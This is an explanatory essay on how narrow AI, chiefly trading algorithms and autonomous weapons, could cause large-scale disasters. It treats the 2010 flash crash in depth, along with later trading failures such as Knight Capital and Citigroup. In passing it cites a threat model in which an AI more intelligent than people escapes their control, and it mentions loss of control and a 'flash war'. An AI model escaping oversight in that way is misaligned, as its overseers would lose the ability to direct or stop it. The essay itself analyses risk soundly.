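# Narrow AI as a source of large-scale disaster: autonomous weapons, trading algorithms and the focus on general AI

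## What narrow AI is and how it could cause a disaster

Narrow AI is software that performs one task or a few related tasks, such as filtering spam or picking out aircraft on a radar screen. Some of it follows rules that a programmer wrote, and some has learned its behaviour from data. Many engineers would not call a fixed-rule program AI, but the term includes such programs here because much of the software that trades shares and guides weapons works by fixed rules.

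Most debate about AI disasters concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or disputed level of AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Some writers argue that an AI system can do great harm even if it does only one thing, provided it controls something hazardous and acts faster than people can intervene. Automated trading and autonomous weapons are the two obvious cases for examining that claim. In automated trading, programs place orders on financial markets without a person approving each one. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Both already exist, and both have a record of accidents.

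### Narrow, general and general-purpose

The boundary between narrow and general AI is somewhat blurred. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes nearly all AI as narrow and defines AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but it adds that AGI is even less well defined than AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the idea measurable. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and reading. Physical skills do not count. On this scale GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Newer models have appeared since, so these scores are more useful as examples of the method than as a measure of current AI.

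Others doubt that a test score can show whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a definition based on performance is only as general as the tasks in the test, and that the party claiming AGI chooses those tasks. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) rejects their claim, arguing that many tests together prove little unless they all measure the same thing.

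Language models are also hard to classify as narrow or general. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, and people use the same model to translate, write code and answer medical questions. Textbooks usually define narrow AI as intelligence limited to a single task or domain. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), calling a language model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a domain meaningless, while calling it general erases the distinction between narrow and general AI. The term "general-purpose AI model" avoids this difficulty because it covers any model that people can use for many tasks, whether or not it is close to AGI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, note that further training or written instructions can adapt such a system to a wide variety of uses, some of them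 harmful. The European Union's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

### Breadth, autonomy, authority and speed

Calling a system "advanced" or "autonomous" can refer to any of several properties. Breadth is the range of tasks it can do. Autonomy is how far it can run without outside direction. Delegated authority is what it may do without a person approving each act. Speed is how quickly it acts compared with how quickly a person can notice and stop it.

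An AI system's breadth is a poor guide to its autonomy or its power to change its surroundings. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score systems from 0 to 5 on generality (breadth), autonomy and efficacy (the power to change the surroundings). A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy and only 2 for generality, because all it does is drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, gets 3 for generality and 2 for each of the others. Of the two, only the car, the narrower system, can run somebody over. The scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements about products that are now old, so the ordering matters more than the numbers, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

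Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score combines how much a system can alter with where it acts. A system with few possible actions in the physical world scores 3, the same as a system with wider reach that has to work through people. The score does not include speed, though they list speed among the things that could improve it.

Autonomy is partly up to the designer. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a developer can give the same model more or less autonomy without changing what it can do. Whoever deploys the system decides how much authority it has. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, a group of engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, rate a system's capability on a five-step scale and then assign the system one of five levels of permission. At the lowest level, the system carries out a bounded task when a person calls it.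 At the middle level, it acts under supervision, and people can approve its steps, reverse them or limit the damage. At the top level, it acts within a policy that people wrote beforehand, with nobody watching each step.

In this scheme, a system's capability limits how much permission it can be given. An image classifier, which is software that labels pictures, is at the lowest level of capability, so it should get only the lowest level of permission. That is sensible practice inside one company, but it doesn't bind anyone else, so an army can still connect an image classifier to a weapon's trigger.

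Whether an action can be undone is separate from who approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. Zheng and colleagues contrast a change to computer code, which a programmer can roll back, with a command to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can undo.

Four cases show how far these properties come apart.

| Case | Breadth | Autonomy | Delegated authority | Speed |
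|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire landmine | None | Needs no attention once armed | Explodes whoever sets it off | Immediate |
| Rule-based sell order | One task | Runs alone once the investor places it | Sells a stated number of shares at a stated price trigger | Fractions of a second |
| Drone with an image classifier | A few kinds of object | Depends on the design | Anything from marking a target to striking it | Seconds |
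| General language model that a bank uses only to sort complaints | Wide | Runs unattended | Forwards each letter to a department | Seconds |

The landmine is the hardest to classify. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, says that the vehicle or victim, rather than the user, triggers an autonomous weapon's strike. A landmine seems to fit, and ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) describes mines as "victim-activated". But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* denies that a tripwire mine is autonomous, because it is only ever on or off and does not select targets. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons also excludes mines, according to its scope statement in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. A tripwire mine contains no software, so it is not narrow AI, but it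 shows that a device with no understanding can kill people its owner never saw. *Anti-personnel mines* reports that civilians made up 84% of casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2023.

The sell order counts as narrow AI, but only just. An investor instructs a program to sell 1,000 shares if the price drops to 90, and the program sells them when it does. The program has no information about why the price dropped, and it is authorized to make only that sale. The investor can cancel the order before the sale, but can reverse the sale only by buying the shares back at whatever they then cost.

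If a drone's classifier draws a box around a vehicle on a pilot's screen and the pilot fires, the software has only given advice. If the drone instead fires whenever the same classifier reports a match, it is an autonomous weapon. According to ICRC (2026), the strike then depends on sensor readings and a "generalized" profile of a target, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar distinction in finance between a program that recommends trades and one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Writing about weapons often blurs this distinction. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for using phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably when some concern technical capacity and others military policy.

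The bank's complaint sorter is the opposite of the drone because it has a great deal of ability but almost no authority to act. It is built on a general-purpose AI model, but the system itself is narrow for as long as the bank keeps it that way. Connecting it to the payments system would make it no broader but would entirely change the harm it could cause.

### How large a disaster

Published definitions of catastrophe differ widely in how much harm they require. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) counts only human extinction or the end of civilization. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a lower threshold of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities", or severe disruption to the global social and political order. It treats existential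 risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, as a special case of catastrophic risk.

"Large-scale disaster" is a looser term with no standard numerical threshold. Here it means an event that kills thousands of people or more, or that does lasting damage to the economy or security of at least one country. A regional war or the collapse of a country's banks would qualify, though either might cause far fewer deaths than Chin's threshold of several million. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that financial collapse or regional war does not by itself imply the disappearance of all humans, and that evidence for one step on the way to extinction does not support the whole path.

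Most of the recorded harm from narrow systems falls below the lowest of these thresholds. US share prices plunged on 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, killing a few airmen. A faulty trading program can ruin the firm that runs it without bringing down the rest of the market. Events of this size are evidence of how a system gets out of control and why nobody stops it in time, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the harm could become.

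### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of that mechanism predates modern AI. The American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He described a normal accident as one that arises from unforeseen interactions in a hazardous system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly that there is little time to stop a failure from spreading. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inherent in the system's design, not because they were frequent, and he concluded that more careful operators would not eliminate them.

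A household accident can illustrate complexity and tight coupling. A man switches on a kettle while an electric heater is running, and the circuit breaker trips. He steps into the corridor to see whether the neighbours have lost power too, and the door locks behind him. He opens the lock from his phone through the home internet router, which has lost power because it is on the same circuit as the kettle. Nothing has broken, and the breaker and the lock have both worked as intended. The system is complex because the kettle and the door are linked in a way he had never had reason to think about. It is tightly coupled because the door took only a few seconds to close. Leaving a spare key with a neighbour would have loosened the coupling and made the lockout only a nuisance.

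Engineers who study the safety of whole systems have reached a similar view. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies their work to AI and stresses that accidents can occur even when no single component has failed, so a developer can check every part and still miss the danger. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that AI components make a system harder for its operators to understand, which makes normal accidents more likely. Reorganising the system is not an easy fix. According to the same paper, decentralising it loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse.

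Perrow did not explain every disaster this way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that he blamed serious managerial failures for the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl. Better management can prevent such failures, but if Perrow is right, only a change in the system can prevent a normal accident. His theory is hard to test, because a plant that has run safely for thirty years could be a counterexample or could still have an accident later.

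### The argument and its premises

The case that narrow AI could cause a large-scale disaster rests on three premises.

1. The harm a system can do depends more on what it controls than on how much it understands.
2. Narrow systems already control parts of financial markets and some weapons.
3. These systems can fail, or people can misuse them, on a large scale before anyone intervenes.

If all three hold, disaster does not require AGI. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues this mainly with an example from biology. An expert with bad intentions needs a model with powerful biological abilities, but the model can be mediocre at everything else. The article also accepts that some risks rely on AGI, especially loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

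Turchin and Denkenberger make the first premise more precise. They argue that the danger from a computer virus containing some narrow AI would depend on how many machines it reached and how powerful those machines were. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons could be dangerous without reaching many machines. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. They think limited systems can be hard to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

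Each premise can be disputed. Against the first, understanding may itself be a way to gain control, since a broadly capable system could obtain access that nobody gave it, while a narrow one depends on people to put it in place. The second may stretch the word "control", since exchanges can halt trading and commanders choose when and where to switch a weapon on. Against the third, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes a series of studies, partly a reaction to Perrow, of organisations that operate high-risk technology and manage to avoid accidents.

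The conclusion also depends on how severe a disaster must be to count. Turchin and Denkenberger take narrow AI seriously as a global danger, but they still think killer drones are more likely to add to instability than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves.

### Three routes to disaster

A single system can fail, as when a radar program labels an airliner as a missile or a coding fault makes a trading program send the same order thousands of times. The harm depends on how much authority the system had and how long it ran before someone switched it off.

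Several systems can also interact badly even when each works as its owner intended. Suppose many investors have left sell orders at slightly different prices. A modest fall triggers the highest order, that sale pushes the price down to the next, and the price keeps falling as each sale triggers another. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside fear a military counterpart, a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems respond to each other's attacks too quickly for humans to step in. No such war has happened. Perrow's theory applies most directly to this route, because the danger lies in the interaction between systems built by different people, none of whom oversees that interaction.

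Finally, someone can use a working system to do harm on purpose. These routes to disaster can combine, as when a manipulator places deceptive orders to make other people's trading programs react.

Chin's framework separates the same cases by whether anyone intended the harm and whether it came from one system or several. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort the causes of AI catastrophe into intentional, structural, accidental and internal. Their internal cause is an AI that is more intelligent than people and escapes their control, which has no counterpart among narrow systems.

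Each route needs its own safeguards. Testing a program alone can reveal its faults, but a firm learns little from it about how the program will behave among competitors' programs, which the firm cannot inspect. Chin recommends addressing these interactions by mapping which systems act on which others. Neither testing nor mapping helps against a government or armed group whose weapon works as designed. Chin's safeguards against deliberate misuse include customer identity checks and stronger security around the models.

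## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in under five minutes and regained most of the loss about 15 minutes later. No news explained either movement. A fall this fast and deep, followed by a quick recovery, has since been called a flash crash. This one is probably the best-documented example of automated systems interacting badly while each does roughly what its owner wants, because regulators had a record of every trade in the market where it started.

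That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors buy E-minis to bet on the whole stock market, and sell them to protect themselves against a fall in shares they already own. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. E-minis traded only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Their prices tend to move slightly before share prices do.

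The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, investigated the crash. Their staff published a preliminary report on 18 May and a full one on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, an article by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues finalised in 2017, quotes the full report at length and studies the event in more detail. The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators' explanation of what triggered the crash drew partly on an early version of the article, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

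### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Prices had been falling for much of the day, trading was unusually volatile, and liquidity (how much investors can buy or sell without moving the price much) was shrinking. At 2:32 p.m. (all times are Eastern), a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a different paper with the same main title, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The program's rule was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

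The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, according to the joint report, as quoted in a December 2010 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first thirteen minutes, at least ten times as fast.

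At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs compete on speed and hold positions very briefly, bought some of the contracts, as did investors who meant to keep them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

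High-frequency traders avoid holding large positions for long, and after several minutes they began to sell what they had bought, often to other high-frequency traders who soon sold again. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. It created a lot of trading but did not bring in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund company's program set its pace by the volume of trading.

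The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42. By 2:45:27 the E-mini had fallen to 1,070 index points, down 5.1% from 1,127.75 at 2:32. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the buying depth at the start of the day. When so few orders are waiting, each sale uses up the best remaining bid and the next seller has to accept a lower price. In about a second the price fell another 14 points, to 1,056.

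An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, starting at 2:45:28. CME had designed it for cascades of automatic sell orders, known as stop orders, and had set it to act whenever the next trade would move the price more than 6 index points in either direction. The next trade would have moved it by 6.5. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Trading then resumed with an auction, as it did each morning.

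Trading resumed at 2:45:33 at a price of 1,056.75. Five seconds later the price began to climb, and by 3:06 it was 1,123.75, almost the same as at 2:32.

The halt covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling after it. Small investors' stop orders kept triggering sales, but there were few buyers. Aldrich and colleagues recount that Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. These prices were possible because dealers often left "stub quotes" in the market, placeholder offers at prices they did not expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 different shares and funds, at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The joint report has separate sections on stub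 quotes and on "broken" trades, which exchanges cancelled afterwards.

### A toy model of the feedback

The selling program's rule created a loop. When other people traded more, the program sold more, and its sales led other people to trade more. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kyle, who co-wrote the 2017 article, says that hot-potato trading raised the volume, which sped up the 9% program, and that the faster selling probably had a larger temporary effect on the price.

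A toy model can show when a loop like this settles down and when it runs away. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its key number, *m*. Let V(t) be the number of contracts that trade in minute t, and let B be the trading that would happen without the program. The program sells a share p of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells sets off *m* contracts of trading, counting the sale itself as one. Then:

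V(t) = B + m × p × V(t − 1)

On 6 May p was 0.09. If volume settles at a steady level V, the equation becomes V = B + mpV, so V = B / (1 − mp). With m = 5, mp is 0.45 and volume settles at B / 0.55, or about 1.8 times B. If m is more than 1 / 0.09, which is about 11, volume never settles and grows without limit.

The table takes B as 6,000 contracts a minute, roughly the E-mini's average over the previous three days.

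| Minute | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 8,700 | 11,400 | 14,100 |
| 2 | 9,915 | 16,260 | 25,035 |
| 3 | 10,462 | 20,634 | 39,797 |
| 4 | 10,708 | 24,571 | 59,726 |
| In the long run | 10,909 | 60,000 | No limit |

With m = 5, the program ends up selling about 980 contracts a minute instead of 540, and would need more than an hour to finish. That would inconvenience the seller but would hardly be a crash. With m = 15, its rate passes 5,000 contracts a minute within five minutes.

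The real market was somewhere in between, though it is hard to say where. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in the May 2014 version of their study that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day. If the loop alone had caused the increase, *m* would have been about 9.7, close to the threshold. The true figure was probably lower, because other investors were also selling heavily and falling prices themselves prompt trading.

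The model also omits prices, so it cannot explain why the E-mini fell. It treats *m* as fixed, although *m* would depend on who else was trading. The real volume could not have grown forever either, since the order was for 75,000 contracts. Even so, the same 9% rule can be harmless or destabilising depending on *m*, which the seller does not control and could not have found by testing the program alone. A minimum price, or a cap on the number of contracts sold each minute, would have broken the loop.

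### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data. For every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, the exchange's records gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second and which side initiated it. E-mini traders have no official roles, so the economists sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The December 2010 draft gives these numbers for 6 May.

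| Category | Accounts | How they traded |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | Like intermediaries, but with by far the most trades |
| Intermediaries | 179 | Bought and sold all day, and held little at any time |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | Mostly bought |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | Mostly sold |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |
| Small traders | 6,880 | Fewer than ten contracts |

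The 2017 article tightened the definitions and called the ordinary intermediaries "market makers". To count as a market maker or a high-frequency trader, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, finish those days with an average net position of no more than 5% of its volume, and keep its position within a narrow band from minute to minute. An account that met these tests kept its label on 6 May whatever it did that day. Sorting accounts by their behaviour during the crash could have excluded those that had abandoned their usual strategy.

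Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, about 15 times their usual net selling for that part of the day. Fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. High-frequency traders could not have taken the other 30,000, because their combined net holding never exceeded about 4,000, even though their 16 accounts traded more than 1.4 million contracts on 6 May, nearly a third of the total. Market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the remaining contracts went to opportunistic traders, some of whom could take on more because they were selling shares at the same time. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in their May 2011 draft that high-frequency traders could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies.

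The economists then tested whether intermediaries had in fact changed their strategies. For each second t, they related the change in a group's holdings, Δy(t), to its past holdings and to price changes over the current second and the previous twenty:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t − 1) + δy(t − 1) + Σ β(i) × Δp(t − i) / 0.25 + ε(t)

Here Δp is the change in price, and dividing it by 0.25 converts it into ticks, the smallest steps in which the price can move. The sum runs from i = 0 to i = 20, α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. The most informative number is β(0). If it is positive, the group tends to buy in the same second as the price rises and sell as it falls. If it is negative, the group tends to buy from people who are pushing the price down, as market makers traditionally do.

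β(0) was positive for high-frequency traders and negative for market makers. High-frequency traders also tended to buy the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price rose. When the economists repeated the test for the crash, the market makers' pattern had changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' had not.

A high-frequency trading program can still make a crash worse while behaving exactly as it did the day before. On a quiet day, selling slightly ahead of a fall in price makes little difference, because prices soon move back. If prices are already dropping and buyers are scarce, the same behaviour pushes prices down further. Shortly before the halt, as prices fell sharply, high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while market makers held theirs until after the halt.

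The economists changed their published conclusions over the years, but not their basic finding. In December 2010 and May 2011 they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not trigger" the crash but "exacerbated market volatility". By May 2014 they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by competing with slower traders for the few buyers available. The summary of their 2017 article says only that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. In the article itself, the economists still report the sale of 2,000 contracts, but say that it "coincided" with further falls. They also warn that the second-by-second test cannot show causes, because prices and holdings affect each other.

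The economists also had no record of orders that never led to a trade, so they could see what high-frequency traders bought and sold but not how many offers to buy those traders withdrew during the crash. The withdrawn offers may matter as much as the trades, since the crash happened because buyers disappeared.

### Disputed causes

Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputes the regulators' account of the trigger, arguing that the fund company never submitted an order that could trade immediately. If so, the program only offered contracts for sale and waited for buyers, which makes it much harder to blame for driving the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained the fund company's trading data, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which immediately accept the best available price. This contradicts Nanex's claim about the orders, but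 it doesn't show how much the program contributed to the fall compared with other sellers.

Aldrich and colleagues broadly support the regulators. They examined trades and waiting orders millisecond by millisecond, and concluded that unsettled market conditions, the size of the Waddell & Reed sale and the way it was carried out were enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, the risk of a flash crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who use up other people's offers to investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. The simulation shows that the regulators' explanation is possible, but the researchers acknowledge that others could also fit the data.

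Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* puts more weight on arbitrage between markets. A large seller of E-minis in Chicago normally has indirect access to buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell shares there. If arbitrage stops, the seller can rely only on buyers in Chicago, and a sale that the whole financial system could absorb becomes far too large for them. The paper offers "suggestive evidence" that this is what went wrong.

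Their evidence is that prices for the same thing diverged seconds before the crash. Unusually wide gaps opened between the E-mini and SPY, and between different exchanges' prices for each of the 31 shares that crashed hardest. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) gives the example of the manufacturer 3M, whose share price on the BATS exchange moved away from its price elsewhere just before it plunged. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. This order supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a sudden shortage of buyers could have caused both the gaps and the crash.

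Two exchange rules may have made the problem worse, and the joint report examines both. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, and "self-help" let an exchange ignore the prices of another exchange that seemed to be malfunctioning. Each rule is reasonable for the exchange that applies it, but in a sudden fall they can cut markets off from one another when sellers most need buyers elsewhere.

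Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, look for the cause in the type of orders that reached the market. Firms that stand ready to buy and sell lose money if the people trading with them know more than they do. Economists call a stream of orders from better-informed traders "toxic", and a firm that notices it has good reason to withdraw. Easley and colleagues measured toxicity by comparing buying and selling in successive blocks of equal volume. They found that it rose in the hours and days before the crash, which would have made the measure useful as an early warning. They also suggested that the crash might not have happened if these firms had stayed in the market.

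Andersen and Bondarenko tested the measure and found that it reached its record high after the crash, not before, and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that the test had used a method they did not recommend. Since the two sides disagree about how to calculate the measure, it would be unwise to rely on it to explain the crash or to warn of the next one.

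The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Many people credit the five-second halt, and prices did turn within seconds of it. The halt stopped the hot-potato trading and gave buyers a moment to place orders. In 2014 Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses like this one. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the reporting of SPY trades changed at nearly the same time. Reports of these trades had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began, so traders were seeing out-of-date prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started marking the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed out of the market because they did not trust the data, and returned once they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea "preliminary and tenuous", and allow that the halt may have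 been necessary but not sufficient.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had contributed to the crash. The CFTC brought civil charges accusing him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. Sarao had allegedly placed large sell orders repeatedly at prices slightly above the market, where they were unlikely to be filled, so that other traders would expect a wave of selling.

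Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted earning $12.8 million by defrauding futures markets over five years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud* (2016). The government had originally accused him of making $40 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Spoofing* (2016). He also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint when he settled the civil case, according to CFTC (2016). A federal court approved the settlement on 17 November, according to the National Law Review.

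The prosecution established that Sarao had manipulated the E-mini market for years, but not that his trading was necessary for the crash. Neither crime he admitted requires proof of that. Even the CFTC's announcement links the case to the crash only "in conjunction with other market events". His admission to the CFTC adds little evidence on this point, because he had no better view than the regulators of what other people's programs were doing.

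Government experts argued that large imbalances of orders far from the current price significantly affect the price's next movements. Aldrich and colleagues tested this on several days' data and found an effect close to zero. They agree that sell orders far from the current price built up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the spoofing charge, but they think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused it. They cannot rule it out completely, because some traders' programs may have been monitoring such imbalances and nobody outside those firms knows how the programs worked. They also point out that if one fairly small trader could set off a crash of this size, the market would be alarmingly fragile. That would be more worrying for anyone concerned about deliberate misuse than a crash caused by a mutual fund's clumsy sale.

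### What the crash is a precedent for

Papers on AI risk cite the crash as a model of two dangers. One is that automated systems can interact in ways nobody intended. The other is gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer direct the result.

The crash is a good model of interacting systems. The program that sold the 75,000 contracts followed a rule that fits in one sentence, and no program involved needed to be intelligent in any broad sense. According to the regulators, nothing broke down. The seller's program kept to its 9% rule, high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and stop orders went off at the prices investors had chosen. The crash is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident, because the link between the 9% rule and the hot-potato trading was hidden and the final few minutes moved too fast for people to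 work out what was happening. The earlier minutes fit less well, because somebody at the fund company could have cancelled the order by hand between 2:32 and 2:41 if anyone had seen a reason to.

The crash is a weaker model of gradual loss of control, because it was sudden and people regained control within the hour. The gradual change had come earlier. On older stock exchanges, specialists had a duty to keep the market supplied with offers to buy and sell. When exchanges became electronic, fast trading firms took over most of that work without taking on the duty. Nobody had that duty in the E-mini market of 2010, and the firms could stop buying at any time. So the crash shows how a market can come to depend on automated systems without anyone deciding that it should. But regulators and exchanges were able to change the rules afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of control.

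The crash briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of US shares, but most of that came back the same afternoon, and nobody died. Some people lost money permanently, including investors who sold near the bottom in trades that the exchanges did not cancel. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2014 that events like this temporarily shake some people's confidence but probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risks.

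The losses reversed quickly because of conditions that other disasters might not share. The companies were worth as much at 3:00 as at 2:30, so buyers had good reason to return, and exchanges could cancel trades at the most absurd prices. If the same fall had come during a real banking crisis, buyers might have stayed away, and in a war between automated weapons, nobody could cancel the strikes.

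## Failures of trading algorithms since 2010 and the risk from learning systems

The 2010 crash happened because many firms' programs interacted. Some later accidents resemble it, while in others a single firm's system caused nearly all the damage. The table compares four of these later accidents. The figures for the first three come from official investigations: the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) and the British Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The figures for the cryptocurrency cascade come from FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) and AMINA's *Market Update* (2025). AMINA is a crypto bank, so it has an interest in giving a reassuring account.

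| Event | Immediate cause | Duration | Loss | Recovery | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Old code on one server | 45 minutes | Over $460 million for Knight | None for Knight, which merged with another firm in 2013 | One firm |
| US Treasury market, 15 October 2014 | No single cause found | 12 minutes | No official total | Nearly complete within the 12 minutes | Interaction |
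| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | A number typed in the wrong field | 14 minutes | $48 million for Citigroup | Share indices fell for only a few minutes | One firm |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | A tariff threat, then forced sales | About a day | Over $19 billion of positions closed | Partial after five days | Interaction |

The $19 billion is the size of the bets that exchanges closed. Traders had made most of these bets with borrowed money, so their own losses were smaller, and the figure is not comparable with the other losses.

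### Failures inside one firm

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for this program, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had turned the old function on.

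When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading.

Knight had chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disused function by name, but they did not usually read such messages. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. According to the SEC, a simple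 second check of the installation could have prevented the failure.

The Citigroup failure began when a trader in London, who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, mistakenly typed the amount into the field for the number of index units and created an order for $444 billion. The software showed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could. Limits that nobody on the desk could override blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm set to sell it gradually over the rest of the day.

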